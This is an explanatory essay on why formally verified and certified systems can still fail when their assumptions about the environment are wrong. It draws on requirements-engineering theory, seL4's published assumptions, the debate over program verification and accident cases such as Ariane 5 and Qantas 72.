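# When formally verified systems failed because their model of the environment was wrong

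## What a correctness proof covers and what it takes for granted

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, or its design, meets a written specification. Engineers have applied it to operating-system kernels, compilers, cryptographic protocols and aircraft software. A proof covers every input, while a test shows only that the program behaved properly on the inputs somebody tried. But the proof is about a mathematical description of the program and its surroundings, which includes many assumptions about sensors, processors, other programs and people. If one of these assumptions is false, the system can fail even though the proof is valid.

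### Specification, program, proof and checker

The specification is a formal statement of how the program must behave. The proof is a chain of logical steps showing that the code, given what its instructions mean, meets the specification. A separate program, the proof checker, checks each step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. People may guide the work, but under the definition used in Rushby's *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009), the tools guarantee the proof.

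"Correct" here means only that the code conforms to its specification. The Computer Things newsletter article *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) gives the deliberately silly example of a function that should add one to a number but subtracts one instead. If the specification says only that the function takes a whole number and returns a whole number, the function is provably correct.

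A model checker explores every possible behaviour of a formal model and looks for one that breaks the stated property. If it finds one, it prints that behaviour as a counterexample. If the model is too big, the checker may give no answer.

In interactive proof, a person builds the argument step by step inside a program such as Isabelle/HOL or Coq, which accepts a step only if the rules of logic allow it. Finding the steps can be very hard, but checking a finished proof is automatic and usually easy.

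Either method has to be sound, which Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, define as never asserting a property to be true when it may not be. Soundness concerns the formal model. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, a paper on the fine print of security proofs, insist that a proof alone cannot establish anything about a deployed system, because the deployed system is a piece of the real world and the model is not. (This limit lies behind a long dispute over whether anyone can prove a program correct at all.)

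### Requirement, specification and environment

Suppose a zoo wants nobody to get in without paying. That is a requirement, something people want to be true in the world, and the zoo's computer cannot bring it about directly. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) works through a version of this problem in which the computer receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the turnstile barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. It receives no signal when a visitor goes in.

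A proof that a program keeps entries from exceeding payments relies on facts about turnstiles. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so entries never outnumber pushes. Nobody can push a locked barrier. The program can therefore meet the requirement by counting coins and pushes and keeping the barrier locked whenever the counts are equal, as long as the lock closes before the next visitor pushes.

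Jackson and Zave strictly separate such facts from wishes, using terms from grammar. An indicative description is about how the environment is, whatever the machine does, and an optative description is about how people would like it to be. An indicative description can be wrong. For example, seeing two pushes in a row at the turnstile with no entry between them would have refuted the first fact above.

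Zave, in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, dates the mature form of the framework to a 1997 paper that she wrote with Jackson. Its core fits on one line:

$$W,\; S \vdash R$$

R is the requirement, S is the specification of what the machine does at its interface with the world, and W is the set of assumptions about the environment. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary taken from the 1997 paper, calls W "domain knowledge". The sign ⊢ means that the right-hand side follows logically from the left. Without W, nothing about paying visitors follows from S. If a child climbs over the barrier, someone has entered without a push, so W is false, and the zoo has a visitor who hasn't paid even though the program locked and unlocked exactly as S specifies.

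Proving a program correct adds further assumptions. The checker usually confirms that the code satisfies the specification S, assuming that the compiler translates faithfully, the processor works as its manual describes, and no other program overwrites the memory. These assumptions also belong in W. A system's environment model consists of all the assumptions in the proof or safety argument about physics, sensors, hardware, other software, attackers and operators.

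### A heater with a bad sensor

In an invented example, a tank of water must stay below 90 °C, which is R. A controller reads a temperature sensor every ten seconds, and its specification S is a single rule: if the reading is 88 °C or more, the heater stays off until the next reading. W has three parts: the sensor errs by at most 1 degree, the heater warms the water by at most 1 degree in ten seconds, and the water gets no warmer while the heater is off.

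The proof is short. Suppose the water is below 90 °C at some reading. If the heater is on for the next ten seconds, the reading must have been below 88, so the true temperature was below 89, and ten seconds of heating leave it below 90. If the heater is off, the temperature does not rise. Either way, the water is still below 90 °C at the next reading. The same argument applies from there, so a tank that starts below the limit stays below it.

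Now the sensor ages and reads 3 degrees low. The water reaches 89.5 °C, the reading is 86.5, and the heater stays on. Ten seconds later the water is at 90.5 °C, already over the limit, but the reading is 87.5 and the heater stays on again. Only at 91.5 °C does the reading reach 88.5 and the controller cut the power. (In the worst case the water gets to just under 92 °C.)

The controller obeyed S at every reading, and the theorem is still true because it covers only tanks whose sensors err by at most 1 degree. R failed because W was false. Rechecking the code or the proof would not have revealed the sensor error, but comparing the sensor with a second thermometer could have done so in a minute.

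The engineers could have assumed less about the sensor. With a cut-off of 86 °C, the same proof works for a sensor that errs by up to 3 degrees. But the heater would then sometimes cut out when the water is only at 83 °C, and the new design would still fail if the sensor read 4 degrees low. Computer Things makes the general point that each dropped assumption makes the proof harder and narrows what people can prove.

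### The verification boundary

The verification boundary separates what people have proved from what they take on trust. The trusted computing base consists of the unproved parts that must be correct for the proof to hold in practice, such as the compiler, the runtime, the operating system, the hardware and the proof checker.

seL4 is a good place to look at a real boundary. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps the programs above it apart, and it has about 10,000 lines of verified code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is the project's public list of what lies on the other side of the line. On ARM processors there are about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel. There are about 1,200 lines of boot code. The hardware has to behave as the formal model predicts. Only the processor and its memory-management unit may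 access memory directly. Some devices can also do so, and one of them could overwrite the kernel, so the proof carries over to a system with such a device only if somebody has verified the device's driver.

The developers know that one assumption on the list is false. Their confidentiality proof, which concerns whether secrets can leak between programs, assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel. The model leaves out timing. The theorem is still valid, but only for the channels in the model.

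Engineers can move the boundary between what is proved and what is assumed. On some processors, an automatic tool now proves that the machine code matches the C code, so the compiler is no longer part of the trusted computing base. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes, recommends widening the boundary as one remedy for bugs in the shim layer, the thin unproved code that connects a proved program to the network, the disk and the operating system. But some assumptions about the physical world always remain, as the seL4 project concedes, and people have to validate them by means other than proof.

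An explicit list of assumptions lets an auditor largely set the proved code aside and concentrate on the listed items. The list helps only people who read it, and Murray and van Oorschot compare such lists to the fine print of an insurance policy. They mention that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to lecture on it. They also sort assumptions by who can make them true. Whoever installs the system controls some of them. For example, seL4's information-flow proof holds only if the installer turns off the delivery of device interrupts. Defenders cannot control others, such as what an attacker can observe and do (the threat model) or whether a memory chip performs to its specification.

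### Four kinds of failure

When a verified system fails anyway, the mistake can sit in four places. The heater can suffer from any of them.

1. A false assumption about the world, meaning physics, hardware, attackers or people. The sensor drifts, or a vandal packs it in ice, or an operator who is tired of waiting fits a stronger heater.
2. A false assumption about surrounding software. The readings pass through a driver that nobody has proved, and when the sensor stops responding the driver goes on returning the last good value. The reading stays at 85 °C while the water boils.
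3. A wrong specification. Somebody types 98 for 88 in the rule, and the code follows the rule as typed. If the engineers have also formalised W and R, the checker will catch this slip, but R may be wrong too: the limit is 90 °C on paper and the lining of the tank softens at 80.
4. A faulty proof tool. The code leaves the heater on at a reading of exactly 88, and a bug in the checker lets the proof through.

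False assumptions about the world or surrounding software are errors in the environment model. Wrong specifications and faulty proof tools are instead errors in the formal work itself, and they can occur even when the surroundings behave as everyone expected.

Real cases do not always fit one category. Computer Things, which has a similar scheme, acknowledges that its boundaries are fuzzy and gives binary search as an example. People had proved the algorithm correct for integers of unlimited size, but in many programming languages a large enough sum overflows. The newsletter classifies this as a case of wrong properties but says it could equally be called a false assumption. A workable test is to ask which statement one would have to drop. The specification of binary search (find the item if the sorted list contains it) can stay, but the assumption that sums never overflow has to go. That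 assumption is about the machine the program runs on, so by this test the error is in the environment model.

Rushby ranks the kinds of failure from personal experience, without counts. Wrong requirements or assumptions seem to him the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, but he treats them as a flaw in the whole safety case, outside the scope of formal verification. Within verification, he worries most about people formalising things incorrectly, then about gaps in what the analysis covered, and least about the tools. He knew of no false theorem from a major verification system that had come into wider use. One reason to trust the tools is that some provers check every proof with a very small core. HOL Light's core has about 400 lines, and a strengthened version of HOL Light has proved it sound. Rushby's ranking is plausible, but it doesn't show how often the environment model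 in particular is at fault, because he groups wrong requirements and wrong assumptions together.

### Proof is not certification

A machine-checked proof shows that a stated property holds of a formal model in every case, barring a bug in the checker. A proof on paper gives less assurance because only human readers check it. Computer Things calls invalid proofs "pretty common" on paper and much rarer when a machine checks them. Mechanising a paper proof removes errors in the reasoning but leaves the assumptions unchanged.

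Model checking a design covers every behaviour of the design, but not of the code that implements it. *10 Misconceptions about Formal Methods* points out that somebody still has to write that code, and it may not match the design.

Certification is a regulator's confirmation that developers built and tested a system to a required standard. The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, published in 2011. FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US aviation regulator, accepts it as one means of compliance but not the only one. The standard lists objectives, activities that satisfy them, and the evidence that developers must produce. The worse the possible failure, the more objectives apply. Rushby counts 28 objectives at Level D of the previous standard, DO-178B, and 66 at Level A, which covers software that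 could cause a catastrophic failure.

None of this has to involve a proof. A supplement called DO-333 lets developers use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests. Describing a draft of the supplement, Brown and colleagues wrote that testing would always be mandatory and that developers should verify every assumption behind a formal analysis.

Regulators examine the development process because they cannot, in practice, measure the failure rate. The target probability of a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion per flight hour, and Rushby cites a calculation that demonstrating this rate by testing could take 114,000 years.

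Certification promises less certainty than a theorem but covers more. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* quotes the stated aim of DO-178C, which is "an acceptable level of confidence" that the software complies with airworthiness requirements. Rushby, in *Safety, Dependability, Fault Tolerance And Verification*, points out that the FAA certifies planes, engines and propellers, not software, and that a system has to be safe rather than correct. The software standard is narrower than the process around it. It mainly addresses whether the code implements its requirements, and code can do that perfectly even when the requirements rest on a mistaken idea of how a runway, a sensor or a pilot behaves. An accident caused by such a mistake refutes no theorem, because the standard never required one. It does expose an error in an environment model, because the argument that the aircraft was safe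 also relied on a W.

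## Arguments about whether a proof can vouch for the world

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist at Xerox and Stanford, warned a congress of physicians in Budapest that a program can be "proven correct" and still not do what people intend. The symposium was about accidental nuclear war, and the United States was considering a missile defence that would need an estimated ten million lines of code. Smith argued that people should not be reassured if such software came with a proof. His main example was a radar in Greenland that had reported the moon as a Soviet attack.

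### What happened at Thule

In Smith's account, the early-warning station at Thule reported a large number of missiles heading for the United States on 5 October 1960. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar's signals. An informal conference decided not to believe the report, because tensions were low, the system was new, and the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York. Smith took the story from a 1972 book, which cited newspaper reports from December 1960.

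Two official histories, both secret when written, can be used to check this account. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a study for the US Air Defense Command, confirms that the rising moon set off an alarm of level five, the highest at the time, at the headquarters of North American air defence (NORAD) in Colorado. The radar swept two fan-shaped beams across the sky, 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. The moon rose through the lower beam and, 20 minutes later, through the upper one. NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the system predicted no points of impact. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, reports that Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, also treated it as false. Engineers then stopped moon echoes from reaching the computer.

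The popular versions are more dramatic than the official histories. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers poised on runways. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* mentions dozens of missiles. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that a massive attack was reported with 99.9 percent certainty, though he adds that accounts differ on whether the people in charge were calm or panicked. Neither official history gives a number of missiles or a percentage in its account of the alarm, and neither mentions bombers on runways. Smith writes that an attempt to override the alarm failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea cable. Ray also records broken cables, but he blames fishing trawlers and does not connect the breaks with the moon.

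The official version is also more useful. Ray says the Air Force's 1957 requirement asked for a system that would reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. The planners had therefore considered harmless things in the sky, but the list, as he gives it, leaves out the moon. They had also planned tracking radars, partly to reduce false alarms, but Thule opened without one because of a spending limit. In both histories, the missing impact prediction revealed that the alarm was false, so human common sense deserves less credit than the story about Khrushchev suggests.

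Nobody had proved the Thule software correct, and the site was still being checked and tested, so the alarm does not refute a proof or a certificate. It does show that the system's model of its environment was incomplete. Smith ended his paper by predicting that "there will always be another moon-rise", and Thule had already had false alarms from other causes. Vehicles near the radar reflectors and the station's own test equipment set off some of them. Satellites and their debris later caused more, until engineers installed another fix in July 1961.

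### Two descriptions that agree

Smith starts from the fact that every model has to leave most things out, because nobody can reason about everything at once. A model for giving a drug might include the patient's weight and leave out the patient's taste in music. But a computer that administers the drug acts on the whole patient, including whatever the model omits.

Smith says that logicians have a precise theory of how programs relate to models, but none of how models relate to the world. A correctness proof doesn't address how the model relates to the world. It shows that a program agrees with a specification, and people write both in terms of the same model. Smith wanted to call this "relative consistency" and thought that calling it correctness was "somewhere between misleading and immoral".

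Smith gives an arithmetic example. A specification requires a program to take a number C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. Somebody writes a program, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, but it returns 1 and 14. If the specification is changed to forbid 1, the program can return −1 and −14. Running the program reveals at once that the specification is wrong. The moon is a harder case because the specification and the program could agree perfectly, and nothing in either would show that the moon had been left out. Simulation doesn't help much because it relies on the same kind of model. According to Smith, people actually rely on a long period of use in the real setting with room for failures, which a missile defence would never get.

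This argument is logically hard to dispute, but it applies to every calculation engineers make, including those for bridges. Smith concedes that proofs are useful because attempting one forces people to spell out their model and exposes many simple bugs. He also says that bad models are where systems "so commonly fail", a claim about frequency that he supports with a few anecdotes.

### Fetzer and his critics

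In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis questioned whether program proofs could earn people's trust. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which colleagues read and test the proof. Proofs about programs are long and boring, so hardly anyone reads them, and they cannot earn belief this way. Automatic proof checkers have since taken over much of the reading.

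The philosopher James Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, thought De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause things to happen in physical machines. Deduction can establish what an algorithm does, but what a machine does is an empirical question. He therefore wrote that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

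Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a review of the quarrel by a logician, quotes a three-step summary that Fetzer accepted with one reservation:

1. Program verification aims to guarantee the performance of a program by mathematics.
2. Mathematics can do this for algorithms, which no machine can execute, but not for programs, which machines do execute.
3. People therefore have little to gain and much to lose by chasing such guarantees.

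Fetzer's reservation was that step 1 described what the field's proponents said, openly or by implication. His main target was Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written in 1969 that one can in principle find out all the consequences of running a program from its text by deduction alone. Barwise quoted the passage without the words "in any given environment", as Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, pointed out in a letter. Those words make Hoare's claim conditional on something like the W of the requirements framework. Barwise replied, reasonably, that the claim is still ambiguous, because "environment" can mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

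In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and blamed the journal for printing it. They argued that nobody in the field claimed an absolute guarantee about hardware, and that the technical literature carefully described the limits of proof. They also argued that if Fetzer's reasoning made verification useless, it would make most of theoretical computer science useless too. In his reply, Fetzer compared his critics to religious zealots. He also narrowed his thesis to say that a lack of certainty did not make verification useless, but that people should not pursue it in the false belief that it could guarantee performance. The editor answered that four well-known computer scientists had reviewed the article and that it had gone through four rounds of revision.

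Fetzer's calmer critics challenged the steps of his argument. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young argued that the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical counterpart is too small to matter. They said that denying any relation between the two would also rule out physical science. John Dobson and Brian Randell criticized both sides, arguing that the field had oversold verification and that Fetzer had mistaken evidence that a program will work for an explanation of why it must.

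Barwise thought the problem was that people kept confusing a model with the thing it models, which he called the Fallacy of Identification. He accepted step 2 as true of all applied mathematics and rejected step 3 for the same reason, since astronomers predict orbits without proving anything about planets. He thought models of computers were better than most, but he was much less optimistic about modelling a computer system's surroundings and users. He wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system "is a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user's beliefs and desires.

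Fetzer was right that no theorem covers a physical machine unconditionally, but this still leaves plenty for verification to do, as his critics correctly argued. The two sides' positions were close by the end. In a later online exchange, Fetzer insisted that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

### VIPER

The question of what "proved" means also came up over a real product, the VIPER microprocessor, which researchers at the British defence ministry had designed for safety-critical uses. Its promoters advertised it as proved correct. Avra Cohn at Cambridge worked on the machine-checked proofs, and the ten letter-writers cited one of her reports, *Correctness Properties of the Viper Block Model*. A block model describes a processor as a set of registers and functional units, well above the level of gates and transistors. Cohn stressed that a proof connects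 one description with another and cannot cover the chip itself.

Fetzer praised her next paper for its sensitivity to the questions he had raised, but had to admit that she was one of three Cambridge scholars who had rejected his analysis in the same issue of the journal.

According to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's history of the affair, a company with a licence for VIPER sued the ministry over the claim of proof. The company went into liquidation before the case came to court, so no judge ruled on what "proof" meant. The dispute was about how far the proof extended. It did not arise from an accident, and VIPER is not an example of a proved system failing because its environment model was wrong.

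### A proof as evidence for a probability

Rushby lists much the same hazards as Fetzer and suggests putting numbers on them. He builds on an idea of Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, that a program may be "possibly perfect". A perfect program never fails, however long it runs. An assessor who has seen the proofs and the test results can hold some degree of belief that this program is not perfect. The chance of failure on a randomly chosen demand then splits in two:

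$$P(\text{fails}) = P(\text{fails}\mid\text{perfect})\,P(\text{perfect}) + P(\text{fails}\mid\text{imperfect})\,P(\text{imperfect})$$

The chance that software fails is at most the chance that it is imperfect, because perfect software never fails and imperfect software, at worst, fails every time. A proof of correctness can therefore serve as evidence about the probability of failure, which is the kind of figure safety engineers need.

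The idea is most useful in systems with two channels, where a complicated program does the work and a simple, proved one monitors for danger. Engineers can't multiply the failure rates of two ordinary programs, because both may fail on the same difficult input. Rushby and Littlewood show that they can multiply the complicated program's failure rate by the simple program's chance of imperfection. If each is one in 10,000, the chance that both programs fail is at most one in 100 million. Of the simple program's one in 10,000, Rushby would allot about one in 100,000 to a bug in the proof tool and most of the rest to mistakes in the formal statements and gaps in the analysis. He thinks a careful assessor could come to believe these figures, but he has not measured them.

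Rushby's definition of perfection includes having the right requirements, yet this budget omits the chance that the requirements or assumptions are wrong, which he leaves to the wider safety case. That may be a sensible division of labour, but somebody still has to add that doubt to the total.

The same arithmetic does it. Let H be the event that the system causes harm over some period, and M the event that everything the proof assumes about the world is true throughout that period. Then

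$$P(H) = P(H\mid M)\,P(M) + P(H\mid \neg M)\,P(\neg M) \;\le\; P(H\mid M) + P(\neg M)$$

The chance of harm, P(H), is at most the chance of harm if the model is right, P(H | M), plus the chance that the model is wrong, P(¬M). The inequality holds because P(M) and P(H | ¬M) are both at most 1.

Suppose a proof bounds the chance of harm at one in a million, given the model, and the engineers see a 1% chance that the model is wrong. The bound on the real chance of harm is then 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001, or about 1%. Tightening the proof's bound to one in a billion would leave the total at about 1%, while halving the chance that the model is wrong would roughly halve the total.

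This figure is an upper limit, and the true one may be far lower, because a false assumption does not always lead to harm. If a wrong model causes harm only one time in a hundred, the total drops to about one in 10,000. The water heater's proof, for example, assumed a sensor error of at most 1 degree. If the sensor reads 1.2 degrees low, starting temperatures vary, and each ten-second burst warms the water by a full degree, the water reaches the 90 °C limit in only about one heating in five. Over a year of heatings it will almost certainly reach the limit at least once, so any estimate of the risk has to include the period it covers. Copies of a system also share its model, so a 1% doubt about the model of a thousand identical heaters is better understood as a small chance that all of them are unsafe than as ten bad heaters.

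M needs to include only the assumptions the proof relies on. The heater's proof needs the sensor's error to stay within 1 degree, which can be true even if the model of the sensor is wrong in other ways. This answers an objection Smith might raise, that every model is wrong in indefinitely many ways, so P(¬M) is 1 and the bound is uninformative. Smith himself allows that only some errors matter when he says that the Thule model failed to match the world in a "crucial and relevant" way.

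None of these arguments yields the 1% figure. Smith and Fetzer establish that deduction alone cannot bring the doubt about a physical system to zero, but their reasoning is consistent with a doubt of one in a billion or one in two. Thule had several unforeseen sources of false alarms in its first year, but it can't settle the matter either, because it was a single station whose system had not been proved correct, and Smith picked it because it had gone wrong. Estimating how often the gap matters requires records from many systems, including those whose assumptions held.

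## Accident reports: certified flight software and wrong assumptions about physical conditions

Accident investigators can often establish which assumption about the physical world was false, and the second at which it began to matter. Four such investigations concern flight software. Regulators had certified three of the systems, all on Airbus airliners, and the builders of the Ariane 5 rocket had qualified the fourth through their own tests and reviews. None had a machine-checked proof, but each had a safety argument that relied on assumptions about the physical world (W).

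### Warsaw, 1993

After landing, an airliner raises its spoilers, panels on top of the wings that destroy the remaining lift. The engines redirect their thrust forwards, and the wheels brake. Spoilers or reverse thrust could bring down an aircraft that is still flying, so the designers of the Airbus A320 had the computers lock both until sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The official Polish accident report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) put online, gives the conditions:

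- The spoilers needed a load of at least 6,300 kg on the shock absorber of each main landing gear, or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides.
- The thrust reversers needed the load on both shock absorbers, with no alternative.
- The wheel brakes needed only wheels turning fast enough on both sides. The report puts this speed at 72 knots in its narrative and at 80% of a computed reference speed in its description of the system.

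The pilots could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers, even in an emergency.

The designers assumed that an aircraft on the runway would very soon press hard on both main landing gear legs or spin the wheels on both sides. This assumption looks safe enough, since the aircraft at Warsaw weighed 58,884 kg and the required load was little more than a fifth of that.

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 approached Warsaw with 70 people on board as a front with heavy rain crossed the airport. Controllers had warned of windshear, a sudden change of wind, and the crew added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. By then the wind had turned and was partly behind the aircraft, which added another 18 knots to its speed over the ground. The pilot was banking to the right against a crosswind, so the right wheels touched down first, hard enough to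 compress the right shock absorber. The left shock absorber did not compress far enough until nine seconds later, because at that speed the wings were still carrying too much of the aircraft's weight.

| Seconds after first contact | Metres past the start of the runway | Ground speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | 170 | Right landing gear touches down |
| 4 | 1,113 | 164 | Pilots select full reverse thrust |
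| 9 | 1,525 | 154 | Left shock absorber compresses; the lock opens |
| 11 | 1,680 | 148 | Spoilers reach their full angle |
| about 13 | 1,830 | 136 | Wheel brakes begin to work |
| 14 | 1,900 | 132 | Reverse thrust reaches full power |
| 31 | 2,800 | 72 | Aircraft leaves the runway |

The pilot had tried the wheel brakes immediately after the first contact and, when nothing happened, asked his colleague to help. Three of the four main tyres were badly worn, and deceleration fell by about 30% on the last 180 metres of runway, where the wheels were sliding on a film of water. The aircraft hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the runway and caught fire. The instructor captain in the right-hand seat and one passenger died, and 51 people suffered serious injuries.

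The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the nine seconds mattered. Between the moment the lock opened and the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed by an average of 1.95 metres per second every second. At the first contact it was moving at 87.5 metres per second. Slowing at the same rate from there, it would have needed

$$\frac{87.5^2}{2 \times 1.95} \approx 1{,}960 \text{ metres}$$

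and it had 2,030 metres left. So without the delay it might just have stopped in time. The estimate is too crude to settle the matter, since tyres grip a wet runway less well at higher speeds. A normal approach speed would also have helped, and it would have let the shock absorbers compress sooner.

The Polish investigators also faulted the crew. A cockpit display showed a tailwind above the aircraft's permitted limit, but the crew neither acted on it nor broke off the landing. These errors explain why the aircraft was so fast and so far down the runway, but the designers' assumption was still false for nine seconds.

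Lowering the 6,300 kg threshold would shorten such delays, but a bounce or gust could then more easily open the lock while the aircraft was still in the air. The water heater's designers faced the same kind of trade-off when they chose a cut-off temperature.

### Ariane 5, 1996

Ariane 5 carried software that had worked well on Ariane 4. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the rocket flew normally for about 37 seconds, then veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the failure to the inertial reference system, which calculates the rocket's attitude and movement from gyroscope and accelerometer readings. The rocket had two of these units, with identical hardware and software, so that one could take over if the other failed.

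The instruction that failed was meant to convert a value called the horizontal bias from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer. Such an integer cannot exceed 32,767, and the horizontal bias had grown larger than that.

The engineers had checked every operation that could raise an exception, an error signal that interrupts the program, and found seven variables at risk. Protecting a conversion takes computing time, and the project aimed to keep the computer's workload at or below 80%. The engineers protected four of the variables but not the other three, including the horizontal bias, because they reasoned that each of those three was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

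For the horizontal bias, the assumption held on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 follows a different path early in its flight and builds up horizontal speed much faster. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables. The project partners had also jointly agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification. The source code did not refer to any justification for leaving the variables unprotected, and the volume of project documents made the assumption very hard for outside reviewers to find.

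The rocket no longer needed the number by then. It came from a routine that aligns the unit before launch, while the rocket is standing still. On earlier Ariane models, the routine kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. If the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could therefore restart it without repeating the alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. The feature was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

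The overflow was in an unneeded number, but it destroyed the rocket because the designers had also assumed that faults come from hardware that breaks at random. Their specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any exception, which is sensible if the spare unit still works. But the spare was running the same software on the same flight, and it had already shut down for the same reason in the previous 72-millisecond cycle. Neither unit had anything physically wrong with it. The main computer then treated a diagnostic pattern from the failed unit as flight data and steered by it.

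The Board wrote that the failure would have shown up in a laboratory test if the supplier had put a unit on a turntable and fed it simulated accelerometer signals for the Ariane 5 trajectory. Nobody ran this test, mainly because the trajectory was not in the specification. The project also ran many simulations of complete flights, but it used software stand-ins for the real units. It had dropped its original plan to include the real units in 1992. Smith's complaint that a simulation relies on the same kind of model as a proof applies here, because the stand-ins did not reproduce the overflow.

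A proof that no conversion overflows would have had to assume an upper limit on the horizontal bias. If that limit had come from Ariane 4, the proof would have succeeded and the rocket would still have exploded. But somebody would have had to write the limit down, and a reviewer could then have compared it with the new trajectory. The Board similarly thought that every mission-critical device should come with a mandatory declaration of its operating limits, and that such a declaration would have exposed the mismatch. It also suggested that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's attitude after the error.

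### Qantas 72, 2008

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying as Qantas flight 72 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 passengers. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from a Belgian solar research centre, summarises the Australian investigators' 2011 conclusions. One of the three units that supply the A330's air and motion data was producing false spikes in the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart got through the flight control computers' checks, and the computers pushed the nose down to escape a stall that was not happening.

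The spacing of the spikes mattered because of how a filter can treat a suspicious reading. A simplified filter, invented for illustration but with the same weakness, works like this:

1. The computer compares one unit's reading with the readings of the other two. If they roughly agree, it uses the reading.
2. If the reading jumps away from the others, the computer ignores it and holds the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
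3. When the 1.2 seconds are over, the computer takes the current reading without comparing it again, on the theory that a brief glitch must have passed.

Suppose the true angle is 2 degrees and each spike reads 50. The computer ignores a single short spike and keeps using 2 degrees. It also ignores a second spike half a second later, because it is still holding the old value. But if the second spike comes 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the hold ends, the computer accepts 50 degrees and lowers the nose.

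A filter like this depends on the assumption that short glitches come alone or close together, which is nearly always true. The Australian investigators called the flaw a "design limitation" and wrote that it mattered only in "a very rare and specific situation". Airbus later redesigned the algorithm and modified the data units' hardware.

The Ariane engineers had left a variable unprotected. Airbus's engineers, by contrast, had expected false sensor data and built a defence against it, but they were wrong about the pattern in which it would arrive. Reviewers can easily miss such a mistake because they get a satisfactory answer when they ask what happens if a sensor gives a false reading.

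Kevin Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, has collected other faults that designers would have called impossible. His paper *Murphy Was an Optimist* describes one that occurred in May 2008, while technicians were fuelling a Space Shuttle. The Shuttle's four control computers were supposed to agree with one another, but they fell into complete disagreement even though all four were healthy. A diode in another box had cracked and was behaving like a capacitor, and the weak signals this produced looked different to different receivers. Engineers add spare computers on the assumption that the healthy ones will outvote a faulty one, but here the healthy ones could not form a majority because they were receiving different values.

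### JetBlue 1230, 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an A320 carrying 124 people from Cancún to Newark, was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped. The plane lost about 100 feet of altitude, according to preliminary text from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), republished by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. The NTSB is investigating.

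An A320 has two elevator and aileron computers, or ELACs, which move control surfaces on the tail and wings. According to a short notice from the French investigators, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the dive lasted four to five seconds and probably happened while control was switching between ELACs. The airline's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, attributed the dive to ELAC 2, which mechanics replaced.

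#### What Airbus stated

On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), located the weakness in one type of ELAC hardware running software version L104, "in case of exposure to solar flares". In the worst case, the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose, could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier versions did not have the problem, so airlines had to go back to L103+ before the next flight.

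Airbus (2025) reported on 1 December that the recall potentially affected around 6,000 aircraft, of which fewer than 100 still needed the change. The repair took only about three hours of work per aircraft. The number that needed it may have been well below 6,000 if other countries resembled the United States. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) applied to 2,007 American aircraft, and the agency estimated that about 550 might need a modification, at a labour cost of $255 each.

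The mechanism that Airbus suspects is a single event upset. A high-energy particle strikes a memory cell or a processor register and flips one bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The chip survives, but a stored number is now wrong. (A bit flip can take a proved program outside its theorem too.)

Airbus's case for radiation, as SIDC describes it, is based on elimination. Its engineers tried many scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out all of them except a single event upset. This conclusion depends on the actual cause having been among the scenarios they tried.

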